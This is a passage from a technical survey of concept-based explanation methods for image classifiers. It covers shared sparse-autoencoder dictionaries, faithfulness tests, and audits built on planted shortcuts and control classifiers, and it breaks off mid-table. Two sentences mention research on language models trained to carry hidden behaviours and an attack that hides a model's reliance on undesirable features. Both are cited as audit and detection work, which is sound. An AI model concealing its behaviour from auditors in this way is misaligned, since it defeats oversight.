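Matching distributions is not nearly enough by itself to align the models' concepts. If white bills and open water were equally common and equally strong, swapping their numbers in one model could leave the distribution unchanged. Training on distributions alone gave a translation score of 0.143, about the same as no alignment, and a consistency score of zero. A few pairs are enough to rule out most of the wrong assignments. With one pair in a thousand, the translation score was 0.602 and the consistency score was 0.544. With one in a hundred, both scores were at least as good as with complete pairing.

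This matters most for comparing a vision model with a language model, where good picture-caption pairs can be scarce. The conservation group can run every photograph through both classifiers, so each photograph provides a pair.

### Shared and private concepts

Models trained on different data will not have all their concepts in common. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore train one shared dictionary and a private one for each model. They first convert the activations of every model to the same length with fixed random projections, and then run them all through a single encoder. A learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, divides the coefficients between the dictionaries:

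$$\hat a_i = (g \odot u_i)\,W_{\text{shared}} + \big((1-g) \odot u_i\big)\,W_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If the gate for "white bill" is 0.9, then 90% of its coefficient goes to the shared dictionary. Unlike in a universal autoencoder, a shared concept here has the same vector for every model.

For the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the two kinds of dictionary together explained 60% of the variance in the activations, and the shared one alone explained 54%. Separate autoencoders explained 71%. Zhu and Luo also trained a linear classifier on each model's projected activations and ran it on the rebuilt activations. The predicted class stayed the same 62–88% of the time when they kept only the ten most important shared concepts for each image, but only 26–48% of the time when they removed those ten. The predictions therefore depend on the shared concepts, at least in these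 newly trained classifiers.

They then froze the encoder and the shared dictionary, and fitted a linear adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP, which had not been used in training. This explained 83% of the variance, but the shared dictionary alone explained only about half, so much of what the method captured about CLIP came from the private dictionary.

The boundary between shared and private concepts also depends on a setting that controls how sharply the gate separates them. Zhu and Luo know of no principled way to choose this setting. If the group found "white bill" in the first classifier's private dictionary, it should retrain with other values of the setting before reporting a difference.

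### One dictionary for four language models

Language models pose an extra difficulty because different models can split the same text into different pieces, called tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) lines up the tokens so that each training example covers the same stretch of text in every model. For each example, the method selects the 128 concepts that are most active across all the models combined. It rescales the coefficients for this selection so that a model with large activations can't dominate it. In half the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

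They trained it on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Used with one model at a time, it explained 96.6% as much variance as autoencoders trained separately for each model. Its coefficients correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate autoencoders whose concepts the researchers matched afterwards. Some of this advantage is expected because the training objective rewards agreement. When the 128 concepts were selected separately for each model, only about 59 were common to all four.

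An automatic procedure wrote one description per concept to serve as its name. Only 17% of the descriptions clearly identified their concept in at least one model, but those worked almost as well across all four models, with an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1.

New models can be added to a shared set of concepts without changing the existing names. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and fitted an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of added model, the frozen dictionary explained 98% as much variance as an autoencoder trained on the added model alone. If the same is true of image classifiers, the group could name its concepts now and use them for a classifier it acquires later.

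A concept with the same meaning in two models can still have different effects. When the researchers scored how each concept relates to the models' inputs and outputs, the scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models. The group could use one water concept for all its classifiers but would still have to test each head separately.

### Fine distinctions between similar classes

For a few selected classes, the main advantage of a shared dictionary is that its concepts stay the same from class to class. The group could check whether both classifiers use the same water concept for coots, herons and gulls, which is difficult with a separate dictionary for each class. The drawback is that the dictionary has to cover every class. A dictionary of 6,144 concepts has about six for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, although most concepts apply to many classes. RSVC used ten per class for each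 network.

Training also favours common properties over rare ones. Suppose coots and moorhens make up 1% of the photographs, and a concept for bill colour would reduce the error on each of those photographs by 10. The average error over all the photographs would fall by 0.1. A concept for foliage that reduces the error by only 1, but in 30% of the photographs, would lower the average by 0.3, so it is more likely to be learned. If only one classifier represents bill colour, the concept for it lowers the average even less. The concepts most likely to be missing are therefore those that separate two similar classes in one model but not the other.

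Figures from Zhu and Luo suggest that this loss is real. They trained linear classifiers on the projected activations of three models, and again on activations rebuilt by a universal sparse autoencoder. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores:

| Model | Accuracy, projected | Accuracy, rebuilt | Top-5, projected | Top-5, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
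| ViT | 85% | 82% | 96% | 96% |
| SigLIP | 75% | 69% | 91% | 91% |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 66% | 89% | 89% |

Top-5 accuracy did not change, but top-1 accuracy fell by three to six points. Since the top five candidates are usually similar classes, the rebuilt activations had probably lost some of the detail that separates them. Zhu and Luo's own dictionary did better, with 86% accuracy, but they report a single figure for all three models, which could hide losses in one of them.

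The group can test the shared dictionary on its coot and moorhen photographs by rebuilding their activations and running each classifier's own head on the result. If a head confuses the two species more often than it did with the original activations, the dictionary has lost part of what separates them, and the group should use one trained on those two species instead.

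## Does the explanation match what the model computes?

Suppose the conservation group's software explains every prediction with five concepts per species and an importance for each concept. The group wants to know whether this list accounts for the scores its classifier gives. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, make the question measurable. They compute class scores from the explanation alone and compare them with the model's own:

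$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(z(x_i),\ s(E(x_i))\big)$$

Here $z(x_i)$ is the model's list of logits for photograph $i$, and $E(x_i)$ is the explanation. The surrogate $s$ is a rule that turns the explanation back into logits, and $d$ measures how far these are from the model's logits. A smaller distance means a more faithful explanation. The result depends heavily on the choice of $s$, because a powerful enough rule might recover the model's logits from an explanation that is uninformative to a reader.

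### Clear pictures prove little

A concept can describe a network's activations well yet have no effect on its prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* gives the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, which a network may represent without needing it to recognise the breed. People often judge a concept by a collage of its top patches, but this collage would show grass whether or not the network used it for the prediction.

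A dictionary can produce readable concepts without being properly trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on an automatic interpretability test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate experiment, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent.

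*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that a network with random weights may preserve structure already in its inputs. A clear concept could therefore reflect the photographs more than anything the classifier learned.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interpretability score for vision models and checks it in a user study. A language model reads captions of image patches, along with the concept's strength on each patch, and guesses what the concept is. The same model or a second one then uses the guess to predict the concept's strength on other patches, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The usual quality measures for sparse autoencoders correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Measuring whether people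 can understand a concept is therefore hard, and it does not show whether the concept is faithful to what the model computes.

### Deleting concepts or rebuilding the output

Most tests of faithfulness are either deletion tests or rebuilding tests. Deletion tests remove concepts in order of importance, usually by setting their coefficients to zero, and record how quickly the model's accuracy falls. It should fall quickly if the importances are right. *FACE* (2025) scores this by the area over the accuracy curve, so higher is better, and also runs the test in reverse by inserting concepts one at a time. Rebuilding tests leave the input unchanged and check whether the explanation reproduces the output.

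The two can disagree badly. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, compared four methods on 500 ImageNet classes, including their own, LAD, which ties each concept to a phrase in advance:

| Method | Same prediction from rebuilt activations | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.939 | 0.952 |
| LAD | 100% | 0.902 | 0.973 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.808 | 0.918 |
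| ICE | 99.7% | 0.545 | 0.907 |

ICE, an older method related to CRAFT, reproduces almost every prediction but does poorly on deletion. When Akash and colleagues replaced LAD's phrase-based coefficients with ordinary learned ones, its deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, but the rebuilt predictions stayed perfect and so did not reveal the difference. They conclude that the phrases guide the method towards directions the classifier relies on. They attribute FACE's lead on deletion to its ability to use any direction the classifier relies on, including directions nobody can interpret.

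### The case against deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests don't properly measure faithfulness. One of their objections is that nobody knows which reading means a concept is absent. Suppose the readings for open water are around 3 in photographs of lakes and around −1 in photographs of lawns. Setting a lake photograph's reading to zero would then leave a quarter of the difference between lake and lawn. Deletion, like erasure, can also disturb overlapping concepts. Averaging over the values a concept might plausibly take would be more accurate, but takes a lot of computation.

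Researchers have not settled on a method for removing a concept either. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, HU-MCD (the method of Grobrügge and colleagues) masks them inside the network, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that first predict named concepts and then use them to predict classes, still uses zero.

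The other objection is that the edited activations may be unlike any the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Repeated often enough, such edits produce points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common ways of editing activations produced unusual activations in practice.

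A non-linear network can behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs, and someone could exploit this. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features.

Most attempts to fix this problem are for tests that delete pixels, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two of them. ROAR retrains the model on the edited images, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the images looking strange. The ROAD paper showed that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class, and its method fills in that area instead of retraining. If the conservation group retrained its model, it would be testing a different classifier from the one it uses.

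### A plain sum over every class

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative is called SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness. Its surrogate is a weighted sum:

$$\hat z_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{c,k}\, u_{c,k} + b_c$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is the coefficient of concept $k$ in the explanation for class $c$, $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the importance the explanation gives that concept, and $b_c$ is the head's fixed offset. The surrogate has the same form as a linear head, and there is nothing to train. Kumar and Ahuja reason that $s$ stands for the mental arithmetic a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so it should be as simple as possible. It should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances.

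They measure the errors over all $C$ classes, once in the logits and once in the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SURF_{MAE}} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i,c} |z_{i,c} - \hat z_{i,c}|, \qquad \mathrm{SURF_{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i,c} |p_{i,c} - \hat p_{i,c}|$$

The second is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions match. Here is an invented example for one coot photograph and three classes:

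| Class | Model's logit | Rebuilt logit | Model's probability | Rebuilt probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coot | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Moorhen | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Gull | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The rebuilt coot logit is exact and "coot" is still the top class, so checking only the predicted class's logit would reveal no error. But the average logit error is 0.5, and 27% of the probability is on different classes than in the classifier's output, because the explanation scores "moorhen" far higher than the classifier does. Both measures are useful because the probabilities barely reflect errors in classes that are far behind, while averaging logit errors over many classes can hide a large error in the one that matters.

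### Random explanations should score worse

There is no list of true explanations to check a measure of faithfulness against, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations for a ResNet-50 that recognises the 101 object classes of Caltech-101. They knew in advance how the three should rank in faithfulness. The perfect explanation is the model's head itself. It has one concept per class, with the direction of the class's weight vector as the concept vector and the length of the weight vector as the concept's importance. The second explanation keeps these concept vectors but draws the importances at random, and the third draws both at random.

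They compared SURF with two earlier measures, each named after the explanation method it came with. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concept coefficients and runs the original head on them. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network, with about a million parameters, to do the rebuilding. The table uses SURF's error scores for all three surrogates:

| Explanation | Surrogate | Same top class | Logit error | Probability error |
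|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Perfect | ICE | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| All random | ConceptSHAP | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |
| All random | ICE | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
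| All random | SURF | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate never uses the importances, so an explanation with random importances still gets a perfect score. The score would not change if the group's software swapped the importances of water and bill. ConceptSHAP's surrogate does worse. It reproduces the top class for 9% of images when given the perfect explanation and for 97.6% when given random concepts. Poor training may partly explain this, but a measure that depends on how well a separate network trains is still hard to trust.

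Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, although its probability error is nearly the same for the last two. The random importances lie between 0 and 1, which probably shrinks the logits so much that the probabilities are nearly equal. The top class also stays the same 97.5% of the time with random importances, so agreement on the top class, as in the first column of LAD's comparison, is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

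### Which methods turn out unfaithful

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven explanation methods, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation of classes | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
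| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |

The first four methods all have slightly larger logit errors than the completely random explanation, whose error is 3.17. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It also most accurately reconstructed a network's estimates of people's ages, with an average error of 3.67 years, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. MCD had the smallest error for a network that detects attributes of faces.

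This is partly because the methods define importance differently. SURF treats an importance as a weight in a sum, but CRAFT's importances are shares of variance and ICE's come from TCAV, so neither was designed to add up to a logit. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* explains that Kumar and Ahuja computed MCD's importances from the head's weights, which suits SURF much better. CRAFT got only 19.6% of the face attributes right, far below guessing. Its coefficients and importances are never negative, so their sum can't count against an attribute, which probably explains much of that result.

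A difference in units can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number would leave the rank correlation unchanged, and CRAFT's is close to zero. Kumar and Ahuja point to the concept dictionaries as a cause. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, then have to reconstruct its logit for images of other classes, such as the coot logit for an image of a barbell.

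A defender of CRAFT could fairly reply that it was never meant to explain the coot logit for a photograph of a barbell. For an audit of a few classes, it seems sensible to report the errors for those classes separately, because the group needs the coot and moorhen logits to be right on photographs of coots and moorhens and can tolerate errors on photographs of barbells.

Adding concepts doesn't reliably help. As the number of concepts grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved and then oscillated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and that plateau is a natural place to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD beat MCD only when both had few concepts, although it had shown a general advantage in its developers' deletion test.

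### What defenders of deletion can reply

SURF works only at the last layer, where the head is linear. The second objection to deletion, that it can produce unrealistic activations, is much weaker there. The logit is a sum, so subtracting a concept changes it by the same amount whether or not the resulting activations are realistic. Unrealistic activations are a serious problem at earlier layers. Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to those layers for future work.

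SURF also gives its best score to an explanation that nobody could use. For "coot", this explanation is a single concept, the coot weight vector, which might mix bill, water and plumage in one direction. Kumar and Ahuja accept this and recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of interpretability.

I think the most convincing reply is that SURF can miss a wrong explanation when concepts occur together. Suppose the coot logit is 1.5 times the water coefficient, and the bill coefficient is always half the water coefficient in the test photographs. An explanation that ignores water and gives the bill an importance of 3 would reproduce every coot logit exactly. SURF would measure no error, and the group would wrongly conclude that its classifier relies on bills. Erasing water from the activations would reveal the mistake. So would testing a photograph of a coot on a lawn, where a bill coefficient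 of 1 and a water coefficient of 0 would give a logit of 3 under the explanation but 0 in the model.

An older version of this dispute concerns ordinary input features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for setting a feature to a chosen value and leaving the others unchanged, even if the data contain no such combination. Suppose the classifier uses only water. If we change the bill and keep the water, the logit correctly stays the same. If we instead average over realistic photographs without a white bill, the logit falls because most of them show moorhens on grass, and the bill looks important although the classifier ignores it.

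*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite view, that such edits test a model at points that never occur in the data and can give implausibly large importances to highly correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data depends on the purpose. An auditor usually wants an explanation that is true to the model, which favours editing. Grant and colleagues add that an unrealistic edit is harmless if the unrealistic part has no effect on later layers, but can mislead if it activates pathways that real inputs do not activate.

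Another solution is to build the model so that the sum is exact, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did. Their sum is exact from any layer because each later layer acts as a linear map whose weights depend on the input. But removing a concept can change those weights, so knowing its exact contribution isn't enough to know what the logit would be without it.

Rebuilding can show that the listed concepts and importances don't add up to the prediction, while erasing can show that the explanation credited the wrong one of two concepts that occur together. The group should therefore run both kinds of test and include its images of coots on lawns.

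### Small changes to the input

A stability test changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks whether the explanation stays the same. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 photographs of retinas, ten from each of four collections. The three concepts examined were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One set of concept readings came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the other from a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture.

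To explain a reading, they divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. They recorded how much the reading changed and fitted a small model to predict the change from the missing regions, giving more weight to copies that stayed close to the original. Then they added a date or an NHS logo to the photograph and compared the new explanation with the old one, using the Jaccard index:

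$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. A score of 1 means that the explanation didn't change. These are the ranges across the four collections:

| Concept | Source of the reading | Date added | Logo added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | MedSAM | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 |
| Blood vessels | MedSAM | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 |
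| Lesions | MedSAM | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 |
| Optic disc | Vision-language model | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Blood vessels | Vision-language model | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Lesions | Vision-language model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |

Neither source is more stable overall, so a single stability score for a whole method would hide a lot of variation. The scores are also coarse. Many are close to 0.43 or 0.67, the scores for two sets of five items that share three or four items respectively, so a single item may separate a poor score from a decent one. Each collection also has only ten photographs.

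The earlier objections also apply to *ConceptSMILE*. It blacks out parts of retinal images, which is deletion with an arbitrary baseline, and Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images may be unrealistic. They chose a non-linear model to predict the changes because it fitted better than linear ones, but a reader can't do its arithmetic in their head. They also say their results don't prove that a concept causes a model's output. The study had only concept readings to explain, with no diagnosis.

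Stability can also mislead. An explanation that listed "white bill" for every photograph would be perfectly stable but worthless. An explanation that changes when the group adds a photographer's watermark to its coot photographs may be right, because the classifier may respond to watermarks. The group should therefore compare the logits before and after adding the watermark. If the explanation changes a lot but the logits barely change, the explanation is probably at fault. A large change in the logits as well means the group has found another shortcut.

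## Would an audit find a dependence that is known to be there?

The conservation group can test whether its audit would detect a reliance on open water by auditing other classifiers, built so that their reliance on water is known. Faithfulness scores can't replace this test, because they compare an explanation with the outputs of the classifier it describes, and nobody knows how much that classifier relies on water.

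As a positive control, the group could train a network to separate photographs with open water from those without it, whatever bird they show. An audit that doesn't rank water first for this network has missed an obvious dependence. For a null classifier, the group would train the same network on its training photographs with the labels shuffled. The labels are then unrelated to the pictures, so any strong dependence on water that an audit reports is a false alarm.

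The group should also write down in advance what counts as a pass. An audit with seven concepts, two layers and several effect measures produces so many numbers that someone can usually find a criterion the audit meets. The pink square on the eiders and the flipped digits were also known-answer tests, but they tested comparisons between models.

### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in several sets of images. In one, networks learned to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and every training X-ray from before puberty carried a hospital's tag. In other versions, stripes or a blurred background marked the class.

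Before testing any explanations, the researchers checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that a network had put in another class and measured how many moved to the marked class. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved whichever signal was added.

TCAV, which measures how often a nudge towards a concept raises a class's logit, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. It missed reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, they could not distinguish the scores of a network that relied on the tag from those of a normal one. Heatmaps also had the opposite problem, often highlighting the tag in networks that ignored it.

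The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how readily they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 without one. A warning lowered the median to 2 for people who saw TCAV results, but left it at 3 for those who saw heatmaps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

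These results are discouraging for finding a watermark that nobody suspects, but less so for testing for a dependence on open water, which the group can name. Tags are also artificial, so success with them doesn't show that a method can recover a natural concept, such as a bill or a pattern in a skin lesion, which varies from picture to picture and tends to occur alongside other concepts.

### Changing the picture itself

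Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring a concept's effect by changing it in the picture and leaving everything else as it was. They first tried this on drawings of a single bar. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. Because they controlled the drawings, they could recolour each bar and record exactly how much the classifier's output changed. Here are three of their results:

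| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect of colour | Effect estimated with an image generator | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier doesn't use colour, but the TCAV score suggests that colour matters. The third column gives the results when a trained image generator produces the recoloured pictures, which is the only option for most real photographs. Goyal and colleagues recommend testing such a generator on one concept that must matter, such as the class label, and one that can't matter, such as a random mark. They add that failing these tests suggests the estimates are wrong, but that the estimates could still be wrong if the generator passes.

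Rahman and colleagues used the same idea to audit melanoma classifiers. Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. They trained it on ISIC 2020, a public collection of skin photographs, and gave it seven adjustable inputs, one for each item on a checklist dermatologists use. The items are pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation (dark blotches), regression structures (scar-like areas where the lesion has faded), blue-whitish veil, streaks, and dots and globules.

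To measure the effect of one input, they do the following:

1. Fix the random starting noise, the overall colour, and the values of the other six inputs.
2. Set the chosen input to 0, generate a picture, and record the classifier's melanoma logit.
3. Raise the input to 1 in steps, and record the logit each time.
4. Repeat this with new starting noise, and average the change from the first picture to the last.

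In symbols, the effect of input $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[z\big(G_i(c_k = 1)\big) - z\big(G_i(c_k = 0)\big)\Big]$$

where $G_i$ is the generator with everything but $c_k$ fixed, $z$ is the melanoma logit, and $m$ is the number of starting noises. If a picture's logit rises from 1.0 to 3.5 with one noise and from 0.5 to 2.0 with another, the effect is 2.0. The researchers repeated the procedure from four starting points: the concept values of real benign lesions, those of real melanomas, and two artificial prototypes.

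The generator first had to be fixed, because about 80% of its early pictures had colours outside the range of nearly all real photographs. This happened because the average colour of the starting noise carried over into the finished picture. Adjusting the noise reduced the share to 7–13%.

The researchers then checked whether each input changed the concept it was named after. A second model, trained on experts' labels, scored the concepts in the generated pictures. Only four inputs (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures) raised the score for their named concept more than any other input did. Even these four also had large effects on other concepts. The pigmentation input raised the score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the score for blue-whitish veil by 7.2. It still met the criterion because no other input raised the pigmentation score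 more.

One possible cause is guidance, a standard technique that makes a diffusion model follow its inputs more closely. The model predicts the noise once with the inputs and once without them, then exaggerates the difference. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that this exaggerates the effect of every input, including those meant to stay fixed. For example, when they changed breast density in mammograms, circular skin markers multiplied as well. Using separate guidance strengths for the changed and unchanged inputs largely prevented this.

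Rahman and colleagues also used guidance, but they kept its strength the same at both ends of each sweep, so some of the exaggeration should cancel out. The generator may simply have learned that veils and dark blotches tend to occur together.

### A control that had learned the wrong thing

Before the first audit, Rahman and colleagues wrote a pass rule into their code. There were two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. For each, the control's own concept had to have the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. The largest effect for a null classifier had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for the melanoma classifiers.

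The ISIC photographs have no expert labels for these concepts, so a model estimated them. To build each control, the researchers trained a network to separate the quarter of the training photographs with the highest estimates from the quarter with the lowest. The null classifier passed. The pigmentation control passed from all four starting points, but the veil control failed from all four. The audit was therefore not valid by its own rule, as the researchers report.

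Only 41 of 33,126 photographs had a veil estimate of 0.5 or more, so the "high" quarter consisted almost entirely of photographs without a veil. The two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil estimate, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and, in the opposite direction, by 1.12 in pigment network. Learning about veils would therefore have done little to help a network separate the groups. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation inputs each raised the network's logit by 4.9, while the veil input raised it by 1.2.

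The audit may therefore have described the control correctly. It's hard to be sure, because the veil input was one of the three that didn't work properly, and even a perfect veil detector might have failed. TCAV passed the same control, but this may not show that it works, because its example photographs came from the same veil estimates and so had the same mixture of concepts.

The conservation group could easily make this mistake. If it built a white-bill control from its ordinary photographs, most of the white-billed birds would be on lakes, and the control might learn to detect water. An audit that then reported water would seem to have failed.

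*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) had found a related problem with an earlier test, which rejected a heatmap method if its maps looked the same for trained and untrained networks. In a picture of only a handwritten digit, both maps may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. When Yona and Greenfeld added a second object that was irrelevant to the label, a method that had failed the original test highlighted the relevant object.

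It helps to check each control before using it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with language models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. They set criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to show its behaviour, and tested their method on the seven models selected this way.

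### Matched pairs

For the four concepts whose inputs worked, Rahman and colleagues rebuilt their controls from matched pairs. They paired each photograph that had a high estimate for the target concept with one that had a low estimate but the same diagnosis and was similar in the other six concepts. A white-bill control built this way would pair a white-billed bird on a lake with a bird on a similar lake whose bill is another colour, so water would not help to tell the two groups apart.

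The matching worked well. Within the pairs, the target concept differed by 2.1 to 4.2 standard deviations on average, and no other concept differed by more than 0.16. For each concept, the researchers trained four controls, three copies of ResNet-50 and one vision transformer. A control passed if its own concept had the largest positive and significant effect from at least three starting points, and a concept passed if at least three of its four controls passed.

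All 16 controls passed, but the same model had supplied both the labels for the controls and the input values for training the generator. If that model mistook hairs for blood vessels, the "vascular" control would detect hairs, the "vascular" input would add hairs, and the test would still pass.

The researchers therefore built new controls with labels from the second model, which had checked the inputs. The regression structures concept yielded only 37 training pairs, fewer than the new rule's minimum of 50, so it counted as not passed. All 12 controls for the other three concepts passed.

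| Method | Controls with the first model's labels | Controls with the second model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | not run |
| TCAV, a standard software package | 0 of 3 | not run |
| Linear fit on real photographs | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

To pass, TCAV had to give the target concept the highest average score in at least six of eight settings. It failed on all four vision transformers and on one ResNet-50. Half the settings used a late layer, where a single TCAV run on a convolutional network can only score 0 or 1. The researchers claim only that TCAV failed in the versions and layers they tried, which seems fair.

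The last row shows the simplest method. It predicts a classifier's logit on real photographs from the second model's concept readings and the average colour, and treats the concept with the largest weight as the most important. Its score of 12 of 12 is circular because the same readings defined those controls' labels. Its score of 16 of 16 is less circular, but matching had removed most of the correlation between concepts, and that correlation is the usual cause of errors in a method like this.

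### Classifiers with nothing to find

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced shuffled labels as a test of explanations. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the random labels, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. One popular kind of heatmap still highlighted most of the digit in each picture, and a viewer could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

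*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

The first null classifier of Rahman and colleagues did not show that their audit was free of this problem, because its logits hardly varied. Its largest effect was 0.09 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, a ratio of 0.02. But the standard deviation of its logits on real photographs was only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Dividing each effect by its classifier's standard deviation raised the ratio to 0.47, well above the limit of 0.25.

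They then trained 17 more null classifiers. Across all 18, the significance test showed a positive effect in 13% of the combinations of input and starting point. Under the ranking rule, four of the 18 would have qualified as pigmentation controls and one as a pigment-network control.

This happens because the test treats each generated sequence of pictures as a separate piece of evidence, so with 64 sequences it can detect a tiny response if it is consistent. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes its output from the picture, so adding large dark blotches will probably shift its logit in a consistent direction. The test correctly detects this shift, which has nothing to do with melanoma.

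The researchers' remedy is a standardised margin:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{k \ne \text{target}} \Delta_k}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real photographs. Here are two invented classifiers for the conservation group, each with open water as the target:

| Classifier | Effect of water | Largest other effect | Spread of logits | Margin |
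|---|---|---|---|---|
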